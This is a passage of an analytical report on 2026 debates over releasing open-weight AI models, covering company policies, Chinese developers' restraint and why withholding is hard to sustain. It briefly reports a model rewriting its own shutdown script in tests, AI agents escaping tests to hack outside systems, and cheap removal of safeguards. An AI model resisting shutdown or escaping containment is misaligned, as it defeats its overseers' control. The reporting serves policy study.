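Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported on the letter's first day, Friday 24 July, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed it, and that these three would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, but Anthropic never did. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) counted 77 signatories by 27 July. A week later there were more than 270, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon, SpaceX, Cohere and EleutherAI.

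OpenAI's signature was the more surprising of the two. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI's spokesperson had also said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questioned whether the big companies' support was genuine.

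OpenAI and Google gave up very little by signing the letter, even though the rapid signing under public pressure looks like the start of a cascade. The signatories asked the government not to restrict open weights, but didn't ask anyone to publish them. Both companies already had smaller open models and could go on withholding their best ones. The letter therefore shows, at most, wide support for a developer's right to publish, which is a weaker standard than a duty to publish.

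Eight of Glasswing's eleven launch partners eventually signed too: Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. They evidently saw no contradiction between using a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public and opposing a ban on open weights.

### Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, had written on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies proposed that the administration ban open-source models. Anthropic was the obvious suspect because it was absent from the letter, and critics accused it of using safety as a pretext to protect its business.

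On 27 July, Amodei (2026) replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would use AI to gain lasting military superiority or repress its own people. He argued that this danger doesn't depend on whether a model's weights are public, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China's army kept secret. His second fear was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open models might be riskier here, but that banning American companies from using them wouldn't help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

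Amodei wanted three other measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He said testing would have to be global to work, so China's government would have to take part. He thought it might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons.

He accepted the letter's points about access, competition and customer control, but denied that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. The outlook for defenders is more hopeful in software, where a patch can take only days, though Glasswing's backlog shows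 that they can fall behind there too.

The reply answers the accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban, which rested largely on unnamed sources and on the company's refusal to sign. Its reasons for refusing fit its earlier views. But critics could still be right about its interests, because chip controls and action against distillation would hold back some of its cheapest competitors. Mandatory tests might also be harder on open models, because a company whose hosted model fails can add filters around it, while a developer of open weights has to make the model itself safer. The New York Times found, according to The Decoder, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Such restrictions on companies could limit which open models people can get almost as much as a ban on open weights would.

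Anthropic was less isolated among AI workers than among AI companies. The day after Amodei's post, it joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers in asking the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, Axios reported. Several of those developers had just signed Nvidia's letter.

### Thinking Machines and release by stages

Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, released the open-weight model Inkling in mid-July and later added a smaller version. The company wasn't on Microsoft's list of signatories in early August. It had set out its own position on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which rejects releasing weights "indiscriminately" and revives the staged release that OpenAI had tried with GPT-2 while Murati worked there.

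In 2019, OpenAI had staged its release mostly by publishing larger and larger versions of the weights. Thinking Machines instead proposed gradually widening access to the same model. Vetted defenders would first use it through an API, and some could then fine-tune it on the company's servers. Vetted safety researchers could study its inner workings, and the public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. At each step, the company would choose the most open option supported by evidence about both the model and society's ability to cope with it. The company cited Glasswing as an example of giving defenders early access. The process need not end in publication, and a model that is too risky now might become safe to publish once defences improve.

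This deals with Shevlane's objection that OpenAI's smaller GPT-2 models were worse at everything, not just at dangerous tasks. It also suits Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service. The company accepted that fine-tuning access allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access, but it can still monitor users and cut them off.

Thinking Machines assessed Inkling in three ways:

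- Its own staff tested the model's knowledge and practical ability in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also tested its response to harmful requests, including ones that combined text, images and audio, in 17 languages.
- Four outside organisations got early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous weapons and hacking skills, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.
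- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the most dangerous abilities that someone could give the model after release, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

Inkling did about as well as other open models in the internal tests. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights probably wouldn't add material risk beyond what those models already posed. This is marginal-risk reasoning again, and its usual weakness is that every release raises the baseline. The company said that not advancing dangerous capabilities was "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling was unusually easy to use or adapt. But it had chosen its own outside testers, and it explained its policy about two weeks after Inkling came out.

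The company admitted it didn't yet have a complete standard. It hadn't decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what would make it pause, or how to measure whether society was ready. It was also unsure whether capability filtering could remove dangerous knowledge, because a model that reasons well might deduce what its developers had left out. It promised a more detailed framework later.

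### What they agreed on and what they didn't

By the end of July, the letter's signatories, Amodei and Thinking Machines had all said that developers can't take back published weights, that open models bring real benefits, and that some testing is worthwhile. The signatories and Amodei also opposed a general ban and wanted targeted measures against unlawful distillation. In these statements, as in the Carnegie paper of 2024, most of the dispute was about how restraint should apply, and that disagreement was still large.

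| Question | The letter | Amodei | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does wide access favour defenders? | Yes, on the whole | The opposite is at least as likely | Uncertain |
| What should happen before release? | No requirement; outsiders can test a model once its weights are open | Mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models | Tests by the developer and outsiders, then wider access in stages |
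| What would justify holding back? | Real and demonstrated harms | Dangerous test results | Too little evidence that the model is safe and society is ready |

The last row concerns the burden of proof, which Kapoor and colleagues had not settled in 2024. The letter's standard has the same weakness as NTIA's decision to wait, since proof of a catastrophic harm would come too late. Requiring evidence of safety before release avoids that problem, but it could keep a useful model private for years, because nobody can test every way that people might alter it.

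Kimi K3 was a hard case for all three positions. A successful attack on a simulated network isn't a demonstrated harm, so the letter's standard gives no reason to withhold the weights. Amodei's mandatory tests would have produced much the same results as those UK AISI and CAISI published, but he named no score that should stop a release. Thinking Machines' approach would base the decision partly on whether companies with small, weakly defended networks were ready for such a model, but Thinking Machines didn't yet know how to measure that readiness.

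## Chinese developers begin to limit what they release, August to December 2026

On 14 August 2026, two weeks after Thinking Machines set out its case for staged release, the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) used a version of that approach. It announced a new model, GLM-5.3, and said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In Baptista and Chen's Reuters report, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release before.

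Z.ai was an unlikely company to go first, because it had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and then missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. Over the next four months, Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek also announced limits of some kind on what they would release.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai had deliberately made GLM-5.3 good at hacking. The company started from the same base model as the previous version, GLM-5.2, and trained it further on longer and more varied tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), these included practising finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments.

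The company compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the successor to the Mythos Preview model that Anthropic had kept from the public in April. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% on the CyberGym test against 83.8% for Mythos 5. It was clearly worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on the ExploitBench test against 78.0%. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

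During the delay, Z.ai gave the model to selected security partners, and Baptista and Chen thought the language it used echoed Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Z.ai also offered to audit some open-source projects, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Wagner called the plan a kind of Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics". Z.ai justified it differently from Anthropic, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed providers shouldn't control them.

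The two-week delay gave Z.ai time to test its safeguards, but it can't have given defenders time to fix much. Some maintainers of open-source software had been struggling to keep up with Glasswing's reports even with the usual 90 days.

Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which describes the restrictions as temporary guardrails. The company had said in August that only verified users would get the most sensitive security functions. It could enforce that rule on its own service but hardly on downloaded copies, where it would also struggle to screen requests and monitor the model's work, two of the safeguards it had listed.

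### Testing GLM-5.3

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found in an assessment published on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's security researchers published on 29 September, cites this finding and argues that the models Anthropic had warned about in April "have now arrived". In June, Anthropic had expected such models to take 6 to 12 months to arrive, but Z.ai published the weights of one in about three.

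Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the main results of Anthropic's two tests.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building a complete attack from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of a program's execution, in 100 tasks from open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

The gap on the first test, about 12% against 14%, is small enough to be chance. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for the same model was 54.4%, so the two companies must have scored it differently, and their figures aren't comparable. The success rates on the second test are low, but GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on it.

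One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 look for bugs in a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them to make a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This result is probably more informative than either score, because it is close to what a real attacker would want and took so little expert time.

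The study found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests but never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards entirely at about $1,200.

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in these findings. Z.ai gives away a competitor to the models Anthropic sells, and a report that Claude's safeguards hold while a rival's fail is good advertising. Fasano and colleagues concede that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help people defend their own systems. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, among other open models, in its defence in July.

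Other evaluators found similar results for the model's ability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The exact failure rates for the safeguards come only from Anthropic, but they are consistent with CAISI's (2026) report in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed people to use it to develop attacks.

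Nathan Lambert, the researcher who had estimated Llama's share of open models in 2024, made the best argument against alarm. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he pointed out that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model, which he thought weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). It does somewhat, but a month is not long, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine. OpenAI had the same problem when it searched for misuse of GPT-2.

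### Leaving out the dangerous lessons

In autumn 2026, capability filtering became Chinese developers' favourite method of limiting what they released. It doesn't depend on a model's refusals, which users can remove.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on 24 October. The company had removed material on cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice environments for reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. It kept material on general programming. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the filtered model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

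The filtered model failed twice as often, 19% of the time against 9.5%. That is a better result than OpenAI got from filtering the biology data for gpt-oss. But 81% is still a high score, and K3.1 Pro was still better at these tasks than its predecessor, so filtering slowed the growth of the skill without reversing it. This was perhaps to be expected, since finding flaws in software is so close to ordinary programming that a model good at programming can't easily be bad at it.

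The comparison also covers only the two versions as Moonshot trained them. It does not show how easily someone could restore the missing material by fine-tuning the published weights. Testing that would take something like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, some of which only vetted organisations can use. Moonshot could therefore publish a model as capable as Mythos Preview and still meet its aim, provided a stronger closed model existed. An attacker without access to the stronger model would gain a great deal from the release.

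Tencent published Hy4 on 4 November. It had limited the model's security training to what it called "defensive" content and had filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). This filtering also makes Hy4 less useful to defenders, who use reverse engineering to understand malicious software and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Moonshot argued that open models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Successful filtering slightly reduces that benefit.

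Alibaba also said it would reduce its advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks because of the risks of releasing their weights. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from a Shanghai news site, mentions the announcement alongside Tencent's but doesn't describe the method or how well it works. Alibaba didn't stop publishing models. TechNode reported another open Alibaba model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on the same day that it published *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

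### DeepSeek's three levels

Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek went furthest in setting out limits in writing. On 3 December it published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", explaining when it would and wouldn't release a model's weights. The summary began by restating DeepSeek's commitment to open weights and its view that openness is not itself the danger.

The policy covers four kinds of risk:

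- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons, including help with designing, obtaining or spreading them
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers
- loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves without permission

For each risk, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It decides on hosted access and open weights separately, so approval for one doesn't carry over to the other.

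Any model that might become open must also be tested without the filters DeepSeek runs on its own servers. DeepSeek had recently commissioned Concordia AI to test its V4-Pro model, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Testing only the hosted service would have understated the rate for the published weights, which come without those guardrails.

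DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each domain by comparing it with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading closed models.

| Level | The model's position in that domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
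| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, recorded internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of these conditions. At L2, DeepSeek should prefer safeguards that still work after release, which favours filtering and safety training over safeguards that run on its servers. The policy also requires staff to record how much a release adds to existing risk and to the cumulative total, so they must at least consider how many small increases add up.

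The red lines are fixed limits on how much danger is tolerable. DeepSeek took them from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five kinds of red line across the four domains, and each depends on where people use the model, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities make the harm possible.

### One model through the policy

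Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and tested it without guardrails. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means more dangerous ability. DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers.

| Domain | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 65 | 45 | L1 |
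| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 60 | 62 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 70 | 35 | L1 |

DeepSeek grades each domain separately because an overall average would hide the problem in one domain. The new model averages 53, well below the closed model's 69. The two L1 results require only the standard assessment, but the L2 result in cyberattacks also requires a red-line analysis, safeguards and the committee's approval.

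The L3 result in manipulation alone is enough to keep the weights private, unless the analysis finds a clear margin between the remaining risk and the red line. Without that margin, DeepSeek might still offer the model through its website, where its filters work, if the separate assessment for hosting allows it. Otherwise it can pause the release, switch to a different version, or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Further training that lowered the manipulation score to 58 would move the model to L2 in that category.

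But the level would also fall to L2 if another company launched a closed model that scored 75, even though the model being rated would be exactly as manipulative as before. The red lines are absolute, so another company's launch doesn't move them. The problem is that only L2 and L3 models have to undergo the red-line analysis, so whether a model gets this absolute test depends on how it compares with other models.

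The level also depends on which test is used. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was ahead of both Mythos 5 and Anthropic's publicly available Fable 5 at finding flaws, which suggests L3, but far behind Mythos 5 at building attacks, which suggests L2. A company that wanted to publish such a model could probably make a reasonable argument for the lower level.

Much therefore depends on the ethics committee, which has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. The teams that test models have to be independent of those that release them. But everyone on the committee could be an employee, and DeepSeek didn't promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 decision. It did promise that each model card would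 list the risks assessed, summarise the results and give reasons for the release, which is a good deal more than it offered with R1 in January 2025.

### The missing document

The policy disappeared from DeepSeek's website within a day. 观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the transparency page no longer listed it, and based its report on a copy that users had saved. No one seems to have reported its return by the end of 5 December, and ChinaTechNews described the policy that day without mentioning that it had disappeared.

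DeepSeek hasn't explained why it removed the file. Many developers had asked whether the policy meant DeepSeek was about to abandon open source, so the company may have wanted to calm them or reword the document. It may also have published the file too early or changed its mind about the contents. The file was only a public summary of internal rules, so the policy could still be in force inside the company. But outsiders can hardly hold DeepSeek to a rule it no longer displays, and until it explains the removal, the policy is better evidence of what DeepSeek was considering than of what it will do.

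### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government was also drafting rules that could affect open models. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTechNews reports that the draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The stated reason is the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

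According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

The exemption clearly protects models that are already out. It may not cover new ones, because a model's weights aren't public until the developer publishes them, and even under the simplified process the developer would need a licence. A general model like GLM-5.3 may also not count as a "tool" for discovering vulnerabilities, though Z.ai sells one built on it. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but leaves out access through websites, apps and APIs. If the final version keeps that distinction, a Chinese company with a restricted model would find it easier to serve foreigners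 through hosted access than to give them the weights. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### Is this a cascade?

Five large Chinese developers announced some form of restraint in under four months. Four of them had helped make open weights the normal practice in China after R1. Together they probably make up more than a third of the country's leading open developers, and Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at roughly a third. They gave public safety as their reason. On a simple count, this looks like the beginning of a norm cascade.

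The count is a bit misleading, because the five didn't adopt the same practice. Z.ai delayed a release, Moonshot and Tencent filtered their training data, Alibaba announced measures of an unknown kind, and DeepSeek wrote a policy and took it down. They share the general idea that a developer should consider a model's danger before publishing its weights. Developers who face the same pressures can also reach that idea separately, whereas a cascade requires that they influence one another.

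AI-driven cyberattacks were one of the pressures. Reuters links Tencent's filtering to a "slew" of them around the world, and Moonshot announced its own measures as fear of such attacks was growing. The attacks explain Z.ai's decision less well, because it acted before most of them. But Z.ai did act after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked outside systems, which ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes. If Lambert was right about the lack of serious attacks linked to GLM-5.3, the companies were reacting more to harm they feared from open models than to harm they knew those models had caused.

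Regulation is a plausible cause, but the draft export controls probably came too late to explain the filtering. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eight days after the draft, and data has to be filtered before a model is trained on it, though Moonshot may have known the controls were coming. There is better evidence of European influence on DeepSeek. "Systemic risk" is the term in the EU's AI Act, and DeepSeek's four domains are almost exactly the four that the EU's code of practice tells developers to assess. The main difference is that the European list includes radiological and nuclear weapons.

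Foreign criticism came before the two clearest changes of behaviour. In July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed attack development, and Z.ai delayed its next model in August. CAISI and its British counterpart also published a similar finding about Kimi K3 in July, and Moonshot filtered its next model. The timing suggests that the criticism may have influenced both companies, which wanted foreign customers. But neither company said that it had, and Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to American restrictions at least as much as a response to American concerns.

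Z.ai plainly borrowed from Glasswing, even while it criticised the closed approach. Tencent announced its filtering eleven days after Moonshot did, but it must have started filtering earlier, so at most it copied the decision to publicise the work. American laboratories also set an example. 观察者网 notes that OpenAI had recently described pausing the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January.

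Concordia AI may be the most interesting influence. It helped write the red lines that DeepSeek adopted, tested DeepSeek's model a week before the policy appeared, and explained to foreign reporters why Z.ai's delay mattered. This closely fits Finnemore and Sikkink's description of a norm entrepreneur. As a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI can also argue for restraint without seeming to speak for an American competitor.

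There was still no sign that the Chinese developers would enforce the norm on one another. An American government body and an American rival criticized GLM-5.3's safeguards. Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek made no comparable complaint, though all three had by then accepted, or were about to accept, that such risks mattered.

The developers had also given up little so far. Z.ai's delay lasted two weeks. KrASIA reports that its shares fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3, but they had risen more than 2,000% between January and late June, and there is little reason to think the delay caused the fall. Moonshot and Tencent gave up some performance in security work, which some customers probably wanted. None of the five developers is known to have permanently withheld a finished model's weights for safety reasons. DeepSeek's policy would require it to do so for a model at L3 without a safety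 margin, which would presumably also be the model it could charge the most for.

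## Why restraint is hard to make routine when weights are open

Many developers held back a model at some point between 2019 and 2026, but withholding was never internalized, Finnemore and Sikkink's term for when a norm becomes a habit that nobody debates. Commercial rivalry explains part of this, as it would for any norm that puts those who follow it at a disadvantage. Open weights add further problems because anyone can copy a published model, which makes it impossible to recall. A few simple calculations help show how serious these problems are, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of how real developers behave.

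### One developer is enough

If 19 developers withhold a dangerous model and a twentieth publishes one just as capable, anyone can download it, and the 19 have achieved little beyond a delay. Most norms still do some good when a few people ignore them. Speed limits, for example, make roads safer even if one driver in 20 breaks them.

If 20 developers could each publish such a model, and each independently holds back with a probability of 0.95, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%, even though 95% compliance would be excellent for most norms. For a 95% chance that all 20 hold back, each would have to do so with a probability of about 99.7%.

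The result changes a great deal with the number of developers and the links between their choices.

| Illustrative assumption | Chance that nobody publishes |
|---|---|
| 20 developers, each 95% reliable, deciding independently | 36% |
| 5 developers, each 95% reliable, deciding independently | 77% |
| 2 governments, each 95% likely to restrain all its developers | 90% |
| 20 developers, each 95% reliable, who always make the same choice | 95% |
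| 20 developers, each 90% reliable, deciding independently | 12% |

Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so the second row may be more realistic than the first. But developers face the decision again with every new model. If five developers each have to hold back four models, they make 20 decisions, which brings the chance back to 36%. As training gets cheaper, more developers can also build models as capable as the ones the leaders wanted to keep private.

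Even imperfect links between developers can help. Suppose an agreement among the 20 holds nine times in ten. Each developer is 99% reliable when it holds and 59% reliable when it collapses. Each still averages 95%, but the chance that they all hold back rises to about 74%. Developers can also make one another less likely to hold back. Altman wanted to publish a model in 2022 partly because he expected Stability AI to do so first. If expectations like his lower everyone's reliability to 90%, the last row of the table applies.

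Honest disagreement about risk also makes restraint harder. If 20 careful developers estimate the risk of a model, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to publish, even if that estimate is wrong. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can do minimal evaluation and then publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

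Individuals can release weights even when companies choose not to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that some employees might do so because they believe in unrestricted access to technology. (Wang is Alexandr Wang, who took charge of Meta's new AI laboratory later that year.) Gated downloads increase the number of people who could leak the files. With 4,000 approved users, as LLaMA had, if each has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, there is only about a 2% chance that nobody does.

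Governments offer the best hope of linking developers' choices. Hedlin cites a count in which American developers produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and French and British developers one each. The American and Chinese governments could therefore reach most of the developers that matter. Hedlin thinks the two governments could agree more easily if both countries had leading open models, because each would then be giving up something comparable. Otherwise an American proposal might look like an excuse to hold back China's AI industry.

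Hedlin opposes restraint by the United States alone, arguing that it would leave the rest of the world with more dangerous Chinese models. Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and prefer such models for some of its own work. Closed laboratories could also sell American open-weight developers the right to train on the output of the closed models.

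This argument is good for ordinary models but weaker for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, because publishing a second model with better safeguards doesn't remove the first. The plan also needs safeguards that users can't strip out, but the filtering that OpenAI and Moonshot tried had only modest effects on dangerous skills.

### Nobody can correct a release

Someone who breaks an ordinary norm can usually stop breaking it, and criticism works partly by giving them a reason to stop. A developer that regrets publishing a model can delete only its own copy. If 100,000 people have downloaded the files and 99.9% agree to delete them, 100 people still have copies, and any of them can upload the model again.

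*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, describes how users also change the copies. They fine-tune a published model, merge it with others, compress it for cheaper hardware or build it into an autonomous agent, then upload the result for someone else to alter. The developer's safety tests cover only the original. Toh and Jain cite one experiment in which researchers removed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot for under $200, and another in which about 100 training examples were enough to remove a model's safety training. Researchers have also removed safety training from a hosted model through its fine-tuning service, but the company hosting the model can detect the attempt and cut off the user.

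After a violation, the norm's supporters can try to discourage the next one but can't repair the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare dangerous weights to a recipe for a biological weapon, which is "irreversibly proliferated" once it is public. They think publishing such weights may be far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to make biological weapons.

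Still, the danger from a published model can fade. GPT-2 worried people in 2019, but by 2024 it was cheap to reproduce. A violation also needn't end the norm for the next, stronger model. Percy and Sandholtz's work on other norms suggests that a norm can survive many violations. Many of the largest models need expensive machines, which at first limits who can run them. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

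The danger fades only if defences improve faster than attackers learn to use the model, which can be hard to achieve in software. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't received them yet. Attackers can therefore use an old model to find new targets in each batch of fixes, for as long as updates are slow to reach users.

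### Small steps add up

A test of marginal risk limits how much each release adds, but it doesn't limit the total. Suppose developers agree that a new open model may be up to 3% better at some dangerous task than the best existing one. If the first model scores 100 and every later release uses the full allowance, scores will keep rising even though each release stays within the limit.

| Release | Score | Rise over the previous release | Rise since the start |
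|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100.0 | None | None |
| First | 103.0 | 3% | 3% |
| Sixth | 119.4 | 3% | 19% |
| Seventh | 123.0 | 3% | 23% |
| Tenth | 134.4 | 3% | 34% |

Every release passes under the relative rule, and if ten different companies make them, each is responsible for only a small part of the rise. A fixed limit of 120 would allow the sixth release and stop the seventh. The relative rule sets no upper limit, so the speed of the rise depends on how often developers publish, and ten releases could take only a few months. DeepSeek's levels have a similar weakness, because a model's level depends partly on what other companies have released.

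A 3% improvement may also matter more than it appears to, because a small gain on a test can produce a large gain in what an attacker achieves. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each step of a 32-step cyberattack, the length of the simulated attack The Last Ones, would complete the whole attack about 3.4% of the time. If its success rate at each step rose by 3%, to 92.7%, it would complete the attack about 8.8% of the time, more than twice as often. This is only an illustration, since real steps aren't independent or equally hard.

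Defenders of relative tests can reply that attackers already have the existing models. If a model that scores 119 is already online, stopping one that scores 123 prevents very little. And if one company ignores a fixed limit of 120, the companies that respect it will keep their models private while people download the violator's model, which may have worse safeguards. This objection is serious, and it means a fixed limit needs a rule for what happens after someone breaks it. If that rule lets everyone else publish up to the new level, a single company can raise the limit for the whole field by breaking it.

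An absolute threshold also needs a reference point that doesn't change when a new model comes out. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Human experts are a more stable standard than rival models, but someone still has to decide which tests count. The altered gpt-oss, for example, might have been above or below such a threshold, depending on whether the tests covered written questions or laboratory procedures.

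The tests have to stay the same as well. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking of models, changes its tests between versions, so *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index to compare models over time. Developers would also need to test the most dangerous version that someone could make from the weights, publish the threshold before they know the score, and let someone outside the company judge the result. They could reasonably raise the threshold when defences improve, but not just because a competitor has published something.

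### Many researchers already believe in openness

Norms apply to people with a particular identity, and many AI researchers and programmers see sharing their work as part of theirs. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, introduces its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by describing broadcasters in New Zealand who built speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who use their phones to diagnose cassava diseases without a signal. He writes that none of them could have rented these tools: "They own it, and that is the whole idea." He also compares open AI with Mozilla's fight to stop one company from controlling access to the web.

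Large institutions support openness too. According to a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University and the Asian Development Bank, the UN's Global Digital Compact recognises that open AI models can help societies meet their own development priorities. A researcher who publishes a model can therefore expect approval from colleagues and from people far outside the field.

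Developers get much less recognition for withholding a model than for releasing it. Users can thank the developer of a published model, but the main benefit of withholding one is preventing attacks, and nobody can observe an attack that didn't happen. Advocates of restraint also have to persuade researchers that open release, which they associate with good science, is sometimes irresponsible. OpenAI was harshly criticized when it made that argument about GPT-2 in 2019.

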